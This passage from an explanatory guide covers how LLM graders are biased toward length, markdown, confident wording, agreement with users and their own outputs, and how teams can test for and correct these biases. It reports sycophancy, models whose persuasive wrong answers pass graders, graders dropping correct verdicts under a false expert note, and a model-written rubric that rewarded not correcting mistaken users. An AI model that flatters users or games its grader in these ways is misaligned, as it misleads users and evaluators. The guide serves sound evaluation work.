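|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Llama and the two Gemini models favoured longer answers even when the extra length added nothing. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. The truncated pairs show that a grader can detect missing content and still have a length bias, so a team needs to test with both kinds of pair.

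To compare answers more fairly, Hu and colleagues match each one with a reference answer in the same length range. This rewards fitting more information into the same space, but like the AlpacaEval regression, it can penalize a model for writing more when the question needs it. Neither method measures whether the extra text was worth reading. If a new version wins on the raw score but not after a correction for length, people should read some of the longer answers to see what the extra text adds.

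### Formatting

Formatting is easier to test than padding because a team can change it while keeping the same words. Software can remove headings, bold type and bullet points from an answer, and the grader can then compare the plain and formatted versions in both orders.

Soumik compared answers in markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, with plain prose that had the same content. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown much more often than prose (a difference of 0.76), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.72), Claude Sonnet 4 (0.68) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.40). GPT-4o was close to neutral at 0.10. For every grader, formatting had a larger effect than position. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini Pro's preference to 0.60 and Claude's to 0.49, which left most of the bias in place.

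Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four graders with a strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 60 human choices, the true figure for people could plausibly be between about 44% and 70%. This sample is enough to show that the most extreme graders overvalue markdown, but not that people are indifferent to it.

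GPT-4o did much worse in the tests by Koo and colleagues. EconoTimes reports that turning an answer into a comprehensive list reversed 39.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts. Besides adding bullet points, this change may reorganise the answer or make it look more thorough. The average reversal rate was 28.6% for lists, 15.4% for a professional tone and 8.3% for technical jargon. Koo and colleagues also estimated these effects and subtracted them from the graders' decisions, which corrected about 31.8% of the shifts.

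Removing all formatting before grading is a simple fix if the team cares only about content, but a poor one if users will see the formatting, since a table or code block can be part of a good answer.

### What voters like and how arenas adjust for it

People like length and formatting too. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength and predicts votes from the difference. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, added the style of the answers to this model:

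log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + style effect

The style effect combines the differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, each with its own coefficient. The length difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), which is then standardized. Fitting the models' strengths and the style coefficients together ranks the models with style held equal.

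Length had by far the largest coefficient, about 0.25. Therefore, if two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer on this scale wins about 56% of votes. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Arena voters may have preferred longer answers, but apparently less strongly than AlpacaEval's grader did. Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised the rank correlation between its model ranking and the unadjusted arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

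Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that their adjustment can't prove that style caused the votes. Stronger models may write longer answers because they explain their reasoning more fully, and voters may be rewarding the explanation. An adjusted ranking is therefore useful alongside the original, mainly for spotting models whose rank depends heavily on style.

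## Testing for bias towards confidence and agreement with the user

A judge that favours confident or agreeable answers can reward dishonesty, whereas one that favours long answers may waste the reader's time. It marks an honest assistant down for admitting uncertainty and for correcting a mistaken user. Judges are also most likely to miss errors that are stated confidently or that match what they already believe, because a firm statement is less likely than an admission of doubt to prompt a check, and few people look up something they already believe.

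### How confident wording hides errors from people

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts contained a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive, and others an instruction to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers, who never saw these instructions, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves and treated their own verdicts as expert labels. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request:

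| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Experts found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the experts. They reported 57% as many errors as the experts did in cautious answers, but only 9% as many in assertive ones. They thought the cautious answers contained the most errors, even though these tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. A team that used these ratings to choose an instruction would have picked one that produced about twice the error rate of the cautious instruction, as measured by the experts.

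The experts checked about 60 answers per style and found roughly 14 wrong among the assertive ones and 6 among the cautious ones. With samples this small, the true error rates for the two styles may be closer together. The experts also knew what the study was testing. But chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The crowdworkers' instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but this was evidently not enough for them to catch the errors.

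Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, and the scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Better answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation does not prove bias. However, in an earlier experiment in the same paper, factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did, which suggests that a single quality rating is a weak check on accuracy.

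### Model graders penalise doubt

Hosking and colleagues could not keep the facts the same across styles. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) came closer by adding phrases to 2,000 finished answers to factual questions. Each answer had one version with a phrase of certainty and another with a phrase of doubt, such as "I'm not sure". Five graders then compared every version with a reference answer.

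Phrases of doubt in answers written by GPT-4 cut the share of right answers that GPT-4o accepted from 92.7% to 73.7%, and the share of wrong answers it accepted from 17.9% to 11.4%. Phrases of certainty hardly changed either figure. When right answers expressed doubt, the share accepted by Llama 3 8B, the smallest grader, fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while the share accepted by GPT-4 Turbo barely changed.

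These graders mostly penalised doubt and gave no extra credit for confidence, but an assistant that never admits doubt still benefits. In a separate test, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. That fell to 22.8% after the researchers added phrases of doubt to GPT-4o's answers. This is an extreme case, because an assistant would normally hedge only some of its answers.

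People who had the reference answers judged plain and hedged answers almost equally well, with 87.3% and 87.0% accuracy. The references probably made them less susceptible to the effect of hedging because, unlike Hosking's crowdworkers, they didn't have to find the evidence themselves. GPT-4o had the same references, but hedging still affected its judgments somewhat.

All five graders are now old, but reward models showed a similar bias in 2026. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets out how a judge that knows the subject should rank four kinds of answer:

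right and direct ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

Every reward model in the study tended to prefer direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, which reverses the last step. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. Research reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that reward models also give the same response a higher score when it ends with a higher stated confidence.

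Graders may overlook less conspicuous hedges. The graders that Chen and colleagues tested usually failed to react when someone removed a word such as "may" from a scientific claim. A grader could therefore penalise an assistant for saying "I'm not sure" and still pass one that overstates its evidence.

### Do judges prefer agreement?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic evidence that judges sometimes prefer sycophancy to the truth. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

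"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The test compared three replies: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that argued convincingly for the misconception. The reward model preferred the sycophantic reply to the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

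The 95% figure comes from an uneven comparison, because each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model, while the correction gave no reasons. The 45% figure is more worrying because the correction in that comparison explained why the user was wrong.

Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each explained correction with the sycophantic reply. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Flattery is unlikely to explain their mistakes, because the replies agreed with an imaginary user and not with them. They probably found the false argument convincing, so hiring raters with no stake in the answer would not solve the problem.

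Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 human preferences from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices between responses. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, after controlling for other features such as truthfulness. But people also preferred truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

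A preference for agreement is only a problem when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a model grader label how valid each user's claim was and how strongly each response agreed with it. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable response from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one:

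| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

(All figures are percentage points.) The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is a preference for responses that correctly agree with a correct user. This is evidence against the idea that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is a clear exception. Arena voters are real users asking their own questions, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The datasets also contain different conversations, so the difference between their results does not prove that the type of rater matters, but it is a good reason to check invalid claims separately.

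### How people rate flattering advice

Preference datasets show which answer people chose but not how it affected them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to respond in one of these two ways.

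Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality (0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point scale). Those who received endorsing replies also became 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones.

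A warmer tone did not explain the difference in rated quality. Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair", so asking raters whether an answer seems biased might not reveal the flattery.

The experiments didn't include a neutral reply, so people may have been marking down criticism as much as rewarding flattery. Either way, a team that relies on user ratings would see the critical reply score lower. In the third experiment, nobody had independently established who was at fault, so it is less clear that the critical reply deserved the higher rating. The first two experiments are better evidence that people give higher ratings to advice that most others would consider wrong.

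### Graders that pass too much or defer to others

Some model graders are lenient even when nobody has stated an opinion. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. The graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

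A lenient grader makes different systems look alike. Suppose 90% of one system's outputs and 70% of another's are valid. A grader that accepts 96% of valid outputs and rejects 25% of invalid ones would pass about 94% of the first system's outputs and 90% of the second's, so it would measure a gap of about 4 points when the real gap is 20.

Majority voting helped little, because nearly all the graders were lenient. AICET instead rejected an output whenever at least 4 of the 14 graders objected, which cut the largest error in a system's estimated quality from 14.8% under majority voting to 2.8%. Another team would need trusted labels to choose its own threshold, since a threshold that is too low rejects good answers.

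A grader may also reach the right verdict and then abandon it because someone else disagrees. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with graders that could run code, query databases and inspect files. They gave each grader a completed task and a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed it and reached the opposite of the verdict the grader gave without the note. Across four graders and five datasets, false notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts.

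In one case, a grader passed the work after confirming that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but with the note it failed the work despite confirming the same rows. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude graders' harmful reversals, the grader likewise reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, which better tools would not fix.

A confident claim from an expert had more effect than a tentative claim or a claim from another model, but even a remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts. On four of the five datasets, false notes were more likely to make graders fail good work than pass bad work. Stated opinions can therefore make a grader too harsh or too lenient, and a test should check for both.

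### The fixed-facts test

A team can measure both biases by keeping the facts the same and changing only the wording or the user's opinion:

1. Collect a few hundred answers with trusted labels, about half of them wrong.
2. Write a confident and a hedged version of each, using phrases that the assistant really produces. Have a person check that the claims have not changed.
3. For each plain answer, write one version of the question in which the user expresses no opinion, one in which the user already believes the answer, and one in which the user believes something else. Leave the answer itself unchanged.
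4. Ask the judge only whether the answer is correct. Use a separate call for each version, or a different person if the judges are human.
5. Compare how often wrong answers pass, then do the same for right answers. Grade the plain versions twice to see how much the verdicts vary anyway.

The following counts are invented. They describe a grader's verdicts on 200 wrong answers and 200 right ones:

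| What the grader saw | Wrong answers passed | Right answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer, no user opinion | 40 (20%) | 176 (88%) |
| Confident answer, no user opinion | 58 (29%) | 182 (91%) |
| Hedged answer, no user opinion | 24 (12%) | 136 (68%) |
| Plain answer, user agrees with it | 66 (33%) | 184 (92%) |
| Plain answer, user disagrees with it | 28 (14%) | 150 (75%) |

The judge passes 18 more wrong answers when they are worded confidently than when they are worded plainly. To see whether this could be chance, the team can count how many verdicts changed in each direction. If 22 wrong answers changed from fail to pass and 4 changed from pass to fail, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand tests if both directions were equally likely. The user's agreement has a larger effect, with the judge passing 26 more wrong answers.

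The grader mostly penalises doubt. When answers are hedged, it passes 16 fewer wrong answers than with plain wording, but also 40 fewer right ones. A team that looked only at wrong answers would miss the drop in right answers, and hedging would seem to make the grader more careful.

These biases could change which assistant wins. Suppose that assistants A and B are both right 80% of the time. A always sounds confident, while B hedges exactly when it is wrong and otherwise answers plainly. With the invented pass rates, their scores are:

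A: 0.80 × 91% + 0.20 × 29% = 78.6%

B: 0.80 × 88% + 0.20 × 12% = 72.8%

B loses to A by almost six points. They should tie if the score is supposed to measure correctness, and B should win if it is supposed to measure overall quality, because B warns users about every error.

### What the remedies lose

Checking each claim against a source gives the judge better evidence than tone. Graders without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit, according to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. But source checks are costly, many references have gaps, and the checks don't measure whether an assistant was suitably confident.

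A team could remove hedges before grading, but hedges can help users. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong contributions when these carried no hedge, and 34% when researchers had hedged all the wrong contributions and no others. But misplaced hedges can do harm. When the system placed the hedges, acceptance of the correct contributions it hedged fell from 87% to 49%, although the differences in this comparison were not statistically significant.

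It therefore makes sense to score confidence separately. The team can grade the claims with their hedges removed, then check whether the assistant was wrong more often on the claims it had hedged than on the others. Hedging every claim would not improve an assistant's score on this second measure.

Hiding the user's opinion is a simple way to stop a judge from deferring to it. A team can rewrite "I think the answer is 1912, am I right?" as "What year was it?" before grading, but the judge then can't tell whether the assistant noticed the user's mistake or corrected it tactfully. Some opinions can't be hidden, such as when a user asks for feedback on their own plan.

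In those cases, the judge can see the opinion and a label for whether it is valid. The grader built by Bhattacharjee and colleagues uses such labels to flag only unwarranted agreement, and it matched the majority verdict of three people on 92% of 299 examples. But someone has to label the claims first, which is difficult when they are moral or personal.

Tact also needs a careful definition. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write a rubric for social harmony, and it rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A safer rubric would award points for tact only if the answer corrected any serious mistake by the user.

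Telling the grader to ignore other people's verdicts is easier, but it makes the grader discard good advice as well as bad. When Brown and colleagues added one such line to the prompt of Claude Sonnet 4.6, false notes overturned 5% of its correct verdicts instead of 18%, but true notes corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts instead of 30%. The researchers wrote the line knowing what kind of note the grader would see, so it might work less well against unanticipated opinions.

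*Reward Bias Substitution* warns that when a score is corrected for one bias, a system trained on it may start to exploit another. For example, models can write longer answers when they are unsure, so a team that stops its grader from penalising hedges should also repeat the padding test.

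## Testing whether a grader favours its own answers

Teams often use the strongest model available as their grader, and that model may have written some of the answers it grades. Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own output over an equally good output by another author. A model that writes better answers should win more votes from any fair judge, including itself, so counting a grader's votes for itself doesn't measure self-preference.

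Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but this doesn't show favouritism by itself, since the eight graders together also ranked Claude's answers first. Qwen 3.8 27B may have favoured itself even though it placed its own answer above only 18.8% of the others, because the other graders ranked its answers lower still.

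To remove differences in quality, the researchers kept the answer fixed and changed the grader:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the model that wrote the answer

On this measure, Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers 0.97 positions too high, Qwen 3.8 27B 0.32 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.94. All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 positions on average out of a possible seven. This still doesn't show that they were wrong to, because the physicians' review of the answers was incomplete. A model also presumably writes the kind of answer it rates highly, so a grader with consistent but unusual taste would get a positive score even if authorship made no difference to it.

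### The claim that models recognise their own text

The idea that models favour text because they recognise it as their own comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B summarise 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by a person or another model, in both orders. In separate prompts, they asked it to pick the better summary and to identify its own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

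The experiment had no quality labels for the pairs of summaries, but the models' preferences could be compared. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged the same pairs by the same standard, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries and GPT-3.5's preference for its own would add up to 100%. The total was higher for every pair of models. This is only weak evidence of favouritism, because models that judged by different standards could also produce totals above 100%.

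Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, and accuracy rose above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship, so the link doesn't seem to be a side effect of training for recognition. The researchers suspect that recognition causes the preference but acknowledge that a correlation cannot prove it.

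### Separating favouritism from ordinary mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start from comparisons where something other than the grader determines which answer is better. This can be an answer key, a set of code tests or, for open-ended tasks, a vote by other models. Self-preference is legitimate when the grader votes for its own better answer, and illegitimate when it votes for its own worse answer. If a share *a* of the grader's answers are better than the opponent's, then:

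bias = (1 − *a*) × rate of votes for its own worse answers − *a* × rate of votes against its own better answers

The first term is undeserved credit that the grader gives its own answers, and the second is deserved credit that it withholds from them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) had already separated legitimate from illegitimate self-preference, and found that much of it in capable models was legitimate.

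An illegitimate vote is not necessarily favouritism. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, and if it guesses, it will vote for its own answer half the time. It may also repeat its mistake when judging. In a discussion of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out that checking an answer implicitly involves solving the question again. A model will therefore tend to agree with its answer for the same reason it gave it.

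Roytburg and colleagues control for this by finding another model that also gave a worse answer to the same question. Feng (2025), in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, gives an example from QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts. One answer is that a ship's crew could calculate their route, and the other is that they could sight alien stars. Suppose that the first is right and the grader chose the second. The grader compares the right answer with its own wrong one, then compares the same right answer with another model's wrong one. The question is equally hard both times, but only the first comparison includes the grader's own work:

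surplus = votes for its own worse answer − votes for another model's worse answer

The surplus is an average over many questions, with each pair shown in both orders. Two results illustrate what the control does (the middle column is calculated from the other two):

| Grader and dataset | Votes for its own worse answers | Votes for other models' worse answers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on QuALITY | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 points |
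| Qwen2.5 7B on AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 points |

Llama voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for its own, so there is no sign that it favoured itself. Without that control, it would seem to favour itself on a third of the questions it got wrong. Qwen did vote for its own worse answers more often than for other models', and with 2,261 worse answers, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Still, most of its 37.6% rate came from difficulty with the comparison.

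The control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 89.6%, the paper's best-known figure, across the 50 combinations of grader and dataset that don't involve news summaries. This supports the introduction, which attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the grader's uncertainty. The abstract can be misread as saying that the statistically significant results cover 89.6% of it.

This average includes reductions of more than 100%, such as Llama's 123%, which offset cases where much of the bias remained. For example, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B kept 23.3 points of its original 65.4-point surplus. Overall, 28 of the 54 combinations still had a statistically significant surplus, so we can't assume that 90% of any particular grader's self-preference is imaginary.

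When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had surpluses between −18 and −23 points. They voted for other models' worse summaries more often than for their own, which casts doubt on the original finding. However, the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse. The newer models' losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, because two summaries can lose to the same rival without being equally bad.

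The researchers also ran the test using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the grader. Averaged over three datasets, Qwen2.5 32B's surplus stayed at about 12 points, so repeating its own mistake can't explain the surplus. Asking graders to reason first gave mixed results. Qwen2.5 7B's surplus fell from 10.3 points to −4.8 on MMLU but rose from 9.4 to 18.9 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* had found that reasoning reduced illegitimate self-preference, but it didn't use this control.

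### Stronger graders are not reliably fairer

It would be convenient if better models were also fairer to others. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested this with 20 models and 100 requests from AlpacaEval. A chat version of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones:

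bias = share of pairs where it picks its own answer in both orders − the same share for an outside answer paired with another outside answer

Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −22.9 points. Thirteen models could identify the much better of two answers at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three were roughly neutral.

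This design only partly implements the control that Roytburg and colleagues introduced. It replaces the grader's answer with an outside one, but it doesn't isolate cases where the grader would be wrong to vote for its own answer. Its baseline is also less informative than it seems. Each outside answer takes a turn as the one being counted, so the baseline should equal half the share of pairs on which the grader's verdict stays the same when the order is reversed. This corrects for the grader's consistency, but not for a preference for a style it happens to write in. Neither design can distinguish that preference from one for the grader's own work as such.

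The labels for equal quality are also rough. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the tolerance for calling two answers equal. If they overrated Claude's answers, Claude could have been right to vote against its own answers. On pairs the researchers had chosen to be difficult, people who grouped 1,000 answers by quality agreed with the automated labels 79.8% of the time. The scores for individual models are therefore uncertain.

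The stricter test gives some support to the main conclusion. On MMLU, the surplus for Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 points at 72 billion. It also rose with size among the Llama and Gemma models. The largest Qwen2.5 model gave 50 wrong answers in the test, compared with 173 for the smallest, so it had fewer mistakes to favour. But a team can't assume that upgrading its grader will remove the bias.

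### Telling the grader whose answer it is

In most of these experiments, the grader had to infer authorship from the text, if it could. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style by having ten models each make 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The models still had recognisable habits, since a simple classifier could identify which one had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

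Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other grader also rated its selections highly. Self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each grader, and excluded two graders that gave almost everything similar scores. With those two graders included, it was 0.18 points, although an analysis that let the effect vary between graders found no significant self-preference.

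The researchers then told the graders that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and made half of these labels false. Selections labelled as the grader's own scored 0.43 points higher, whether or not the grader had made them. Actual authorship had no detectable effect. All ten graders shifted in this direction, but in different ways. Compared with its scores for unlabelled selections, Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 gave lower scores to those labelled as another model's.

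Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect on written research proposals. Labelling proposals as the grader's own raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so the direction of a label's effect can depend on the criterion.

Model names seem to matter less. When Ansari and colleagues showed the model's name beside each medical answer, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. A name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" identifies the grader's own work only if the grader associates that name with itself, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous.

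A team should therefore hide authorship and do the grading in a fresh conversation. If an assistant grades an answer in the same conversation where it wrote it, the transcript shows that the answer is its own. But hiding authorship won't remove a preference for familiar writing. The medical graders favoured their own answers even without labels.

### Favouritism towards relatives

A different model from the same developer may not be neutral either. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had older models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families judge answers from all four families, with no model judging its own output. A simple comparison of each grader's support for its own family with its support for the others gave Qwen a bias of 16.0 points and Yi almost none (−0.4). But these scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers.

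Comparing graders on the same family's answers gives a different result. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen grader and 54.4% from the other three. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi grader and 42.1% from the others. Both families gained 7.6 points from a grader from their own family, while Gemma gained 8.4 and Llama 3.4. Yi's weaker answers had hidden the Yi grader's bias.

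Graders' preference for their own answers was no smaller after Awuni and colleagues adjusted for people's verdicts on some of the same pairs. The preference seems to have a lot to do with familiarity, because text from the graders' own model family was easier for them to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity was the cause, since text could be both predictable and good for the same reason.

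Graders don't always favour models from their own family. In the dental-coach study, DeShong and colleagues checked whether graders from the Qwen and Granite families favoured small models from their own families, using a Gemma grader as a control. Neither did, and in the only statistically clear difference, the Qwen grader scored the other family's model, Granite, higher on correctness than the Gemma grader did. The study covered one narrow task and two candidate models, so it can't rule out favouritism elsewhere.

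Less evidence exists about models trained on a grader's output. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites research in which graders preferred such "inherited students". *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of graders that handle images and text, found that LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour successors that shared much of its training process. Sharing a training process differs from learning from the grader's answers, but both could make a model's output more familiar to the grader.

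This matters most when a team trains a model on a grader's answers and then uses the same grader to judge whether the new version is better. The training makes the new version more similar to the grader than the old one was, so the bias no longer cancels out when the two are compared. The new version's score may therefore rise even if its quality doesn't.

### An outside grader, a panel or a correction

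For comparing versions of one assistant, the simplest choice is a grader that comes from another developer and didn't supply any of the training data. This avoids direct self-preference at no extra cost per verdict. It doesn't guarantee independence, because graders also tend to favour models that make errors similar to their own, according to research reported by The Decoder. The outside grader also has to be good at the task, because a grader that misses most of the bad answers may do more damage than a small self-preference.

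A team comparing models from several developers may not have a good grader that is unrelated to all of them. A panel of graders can help if no model family dominates it. In the four-family experiment, a panel with one grader related to one of the candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons.

*CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models without labelled data, drops any grader that shares a developer with the model being scored. This stops graders from favouring their own developer's models, but it can make scores incomparable. Suppose three graders would pass 80%, 70% and 60% of the same answers. A model from the strictest grader's developer would average 75% from the other two graders, while an equally good model from the most lenient grader's developer would average 65%. Before comparing the models, a team has to adjust for each grader's strictness,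 using answers that all three have scored.

Changing the prompt is easier but less dependable. Yang and colleagues had four biased graders choose the better answer on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This reduced measured bias by only 31.5% on average. In the medical study, self-preference was about the same with a rubric (1.22 positions) as without one (1.26).

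If a related grader is clearly the most accurate one available, the team can keep it and measure the surplus on its own task. To do this, it needs questions that have trusted labels and that both the grader and another model answered incorrectly. Qwen2.5 7B's result on MATH-500 implies that the surplus varied by about 30 points from question to question. With that much variation, the team would need roughly 280 such questions for an 80% chance of detecting a surplus of 5 points.

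Correcting an overall win rate requires the grader's error rates on both right and wrong answers, estimated separately for related and unrelated models. Subtracting the surplus on wrong answers from the win rate isn't a valid correction, because the surplus doesn't measure how the grader treats right answers.

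## Correcting a judged score with a few trusted labels

Once a team knows how often its grader is wrong in each direction, it can use the grader's scores to estimate the true ones. Suppose the grader marks each answer as a pass or a fail, and the team has trusted labels for some answers. Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. A grader that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

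### Working back from the pass rate

The answers that pass include the good ones that the grader recognises and the bad ones that slip through. If a share *t* of all the answers is truly good, then:

pass rate = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

For example, if half the answers are good, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7, the pass rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50%, or 60%. Solving the equation for *t* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

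*t* = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), which is 0.30 / 0.60, or the true 50%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to model graders and shows that the direction of the error depends on how accurate the system is. With these error rates, the raw score is too high for any system that is right less than 75% of the time and too low for any system above that. A system that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so its real 40-point lead over the 50% system would appear as 24 points.

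The denominator, 0.6 here, is the factor by which the grader shrinks real gaps. For the lenient graders in the AICET study of programming feedback, it was about 0.21, which is why a 20-point gap appeared as 4 points. Dividing by a small denominator magnifies any noise in the pass rate and any mistake in the two error rates. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the grader passes good and bad answers at the same rate, and no formula can recover the true share from its verdicts.

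### A new version can change the error rates

Suppose the team trains a new version that is still right 50% of the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive and the grader's specificity falls to 0.6. The pass rate is now 45% + 20%, or 65%, which is five points higher even though the answers are no more accurate.

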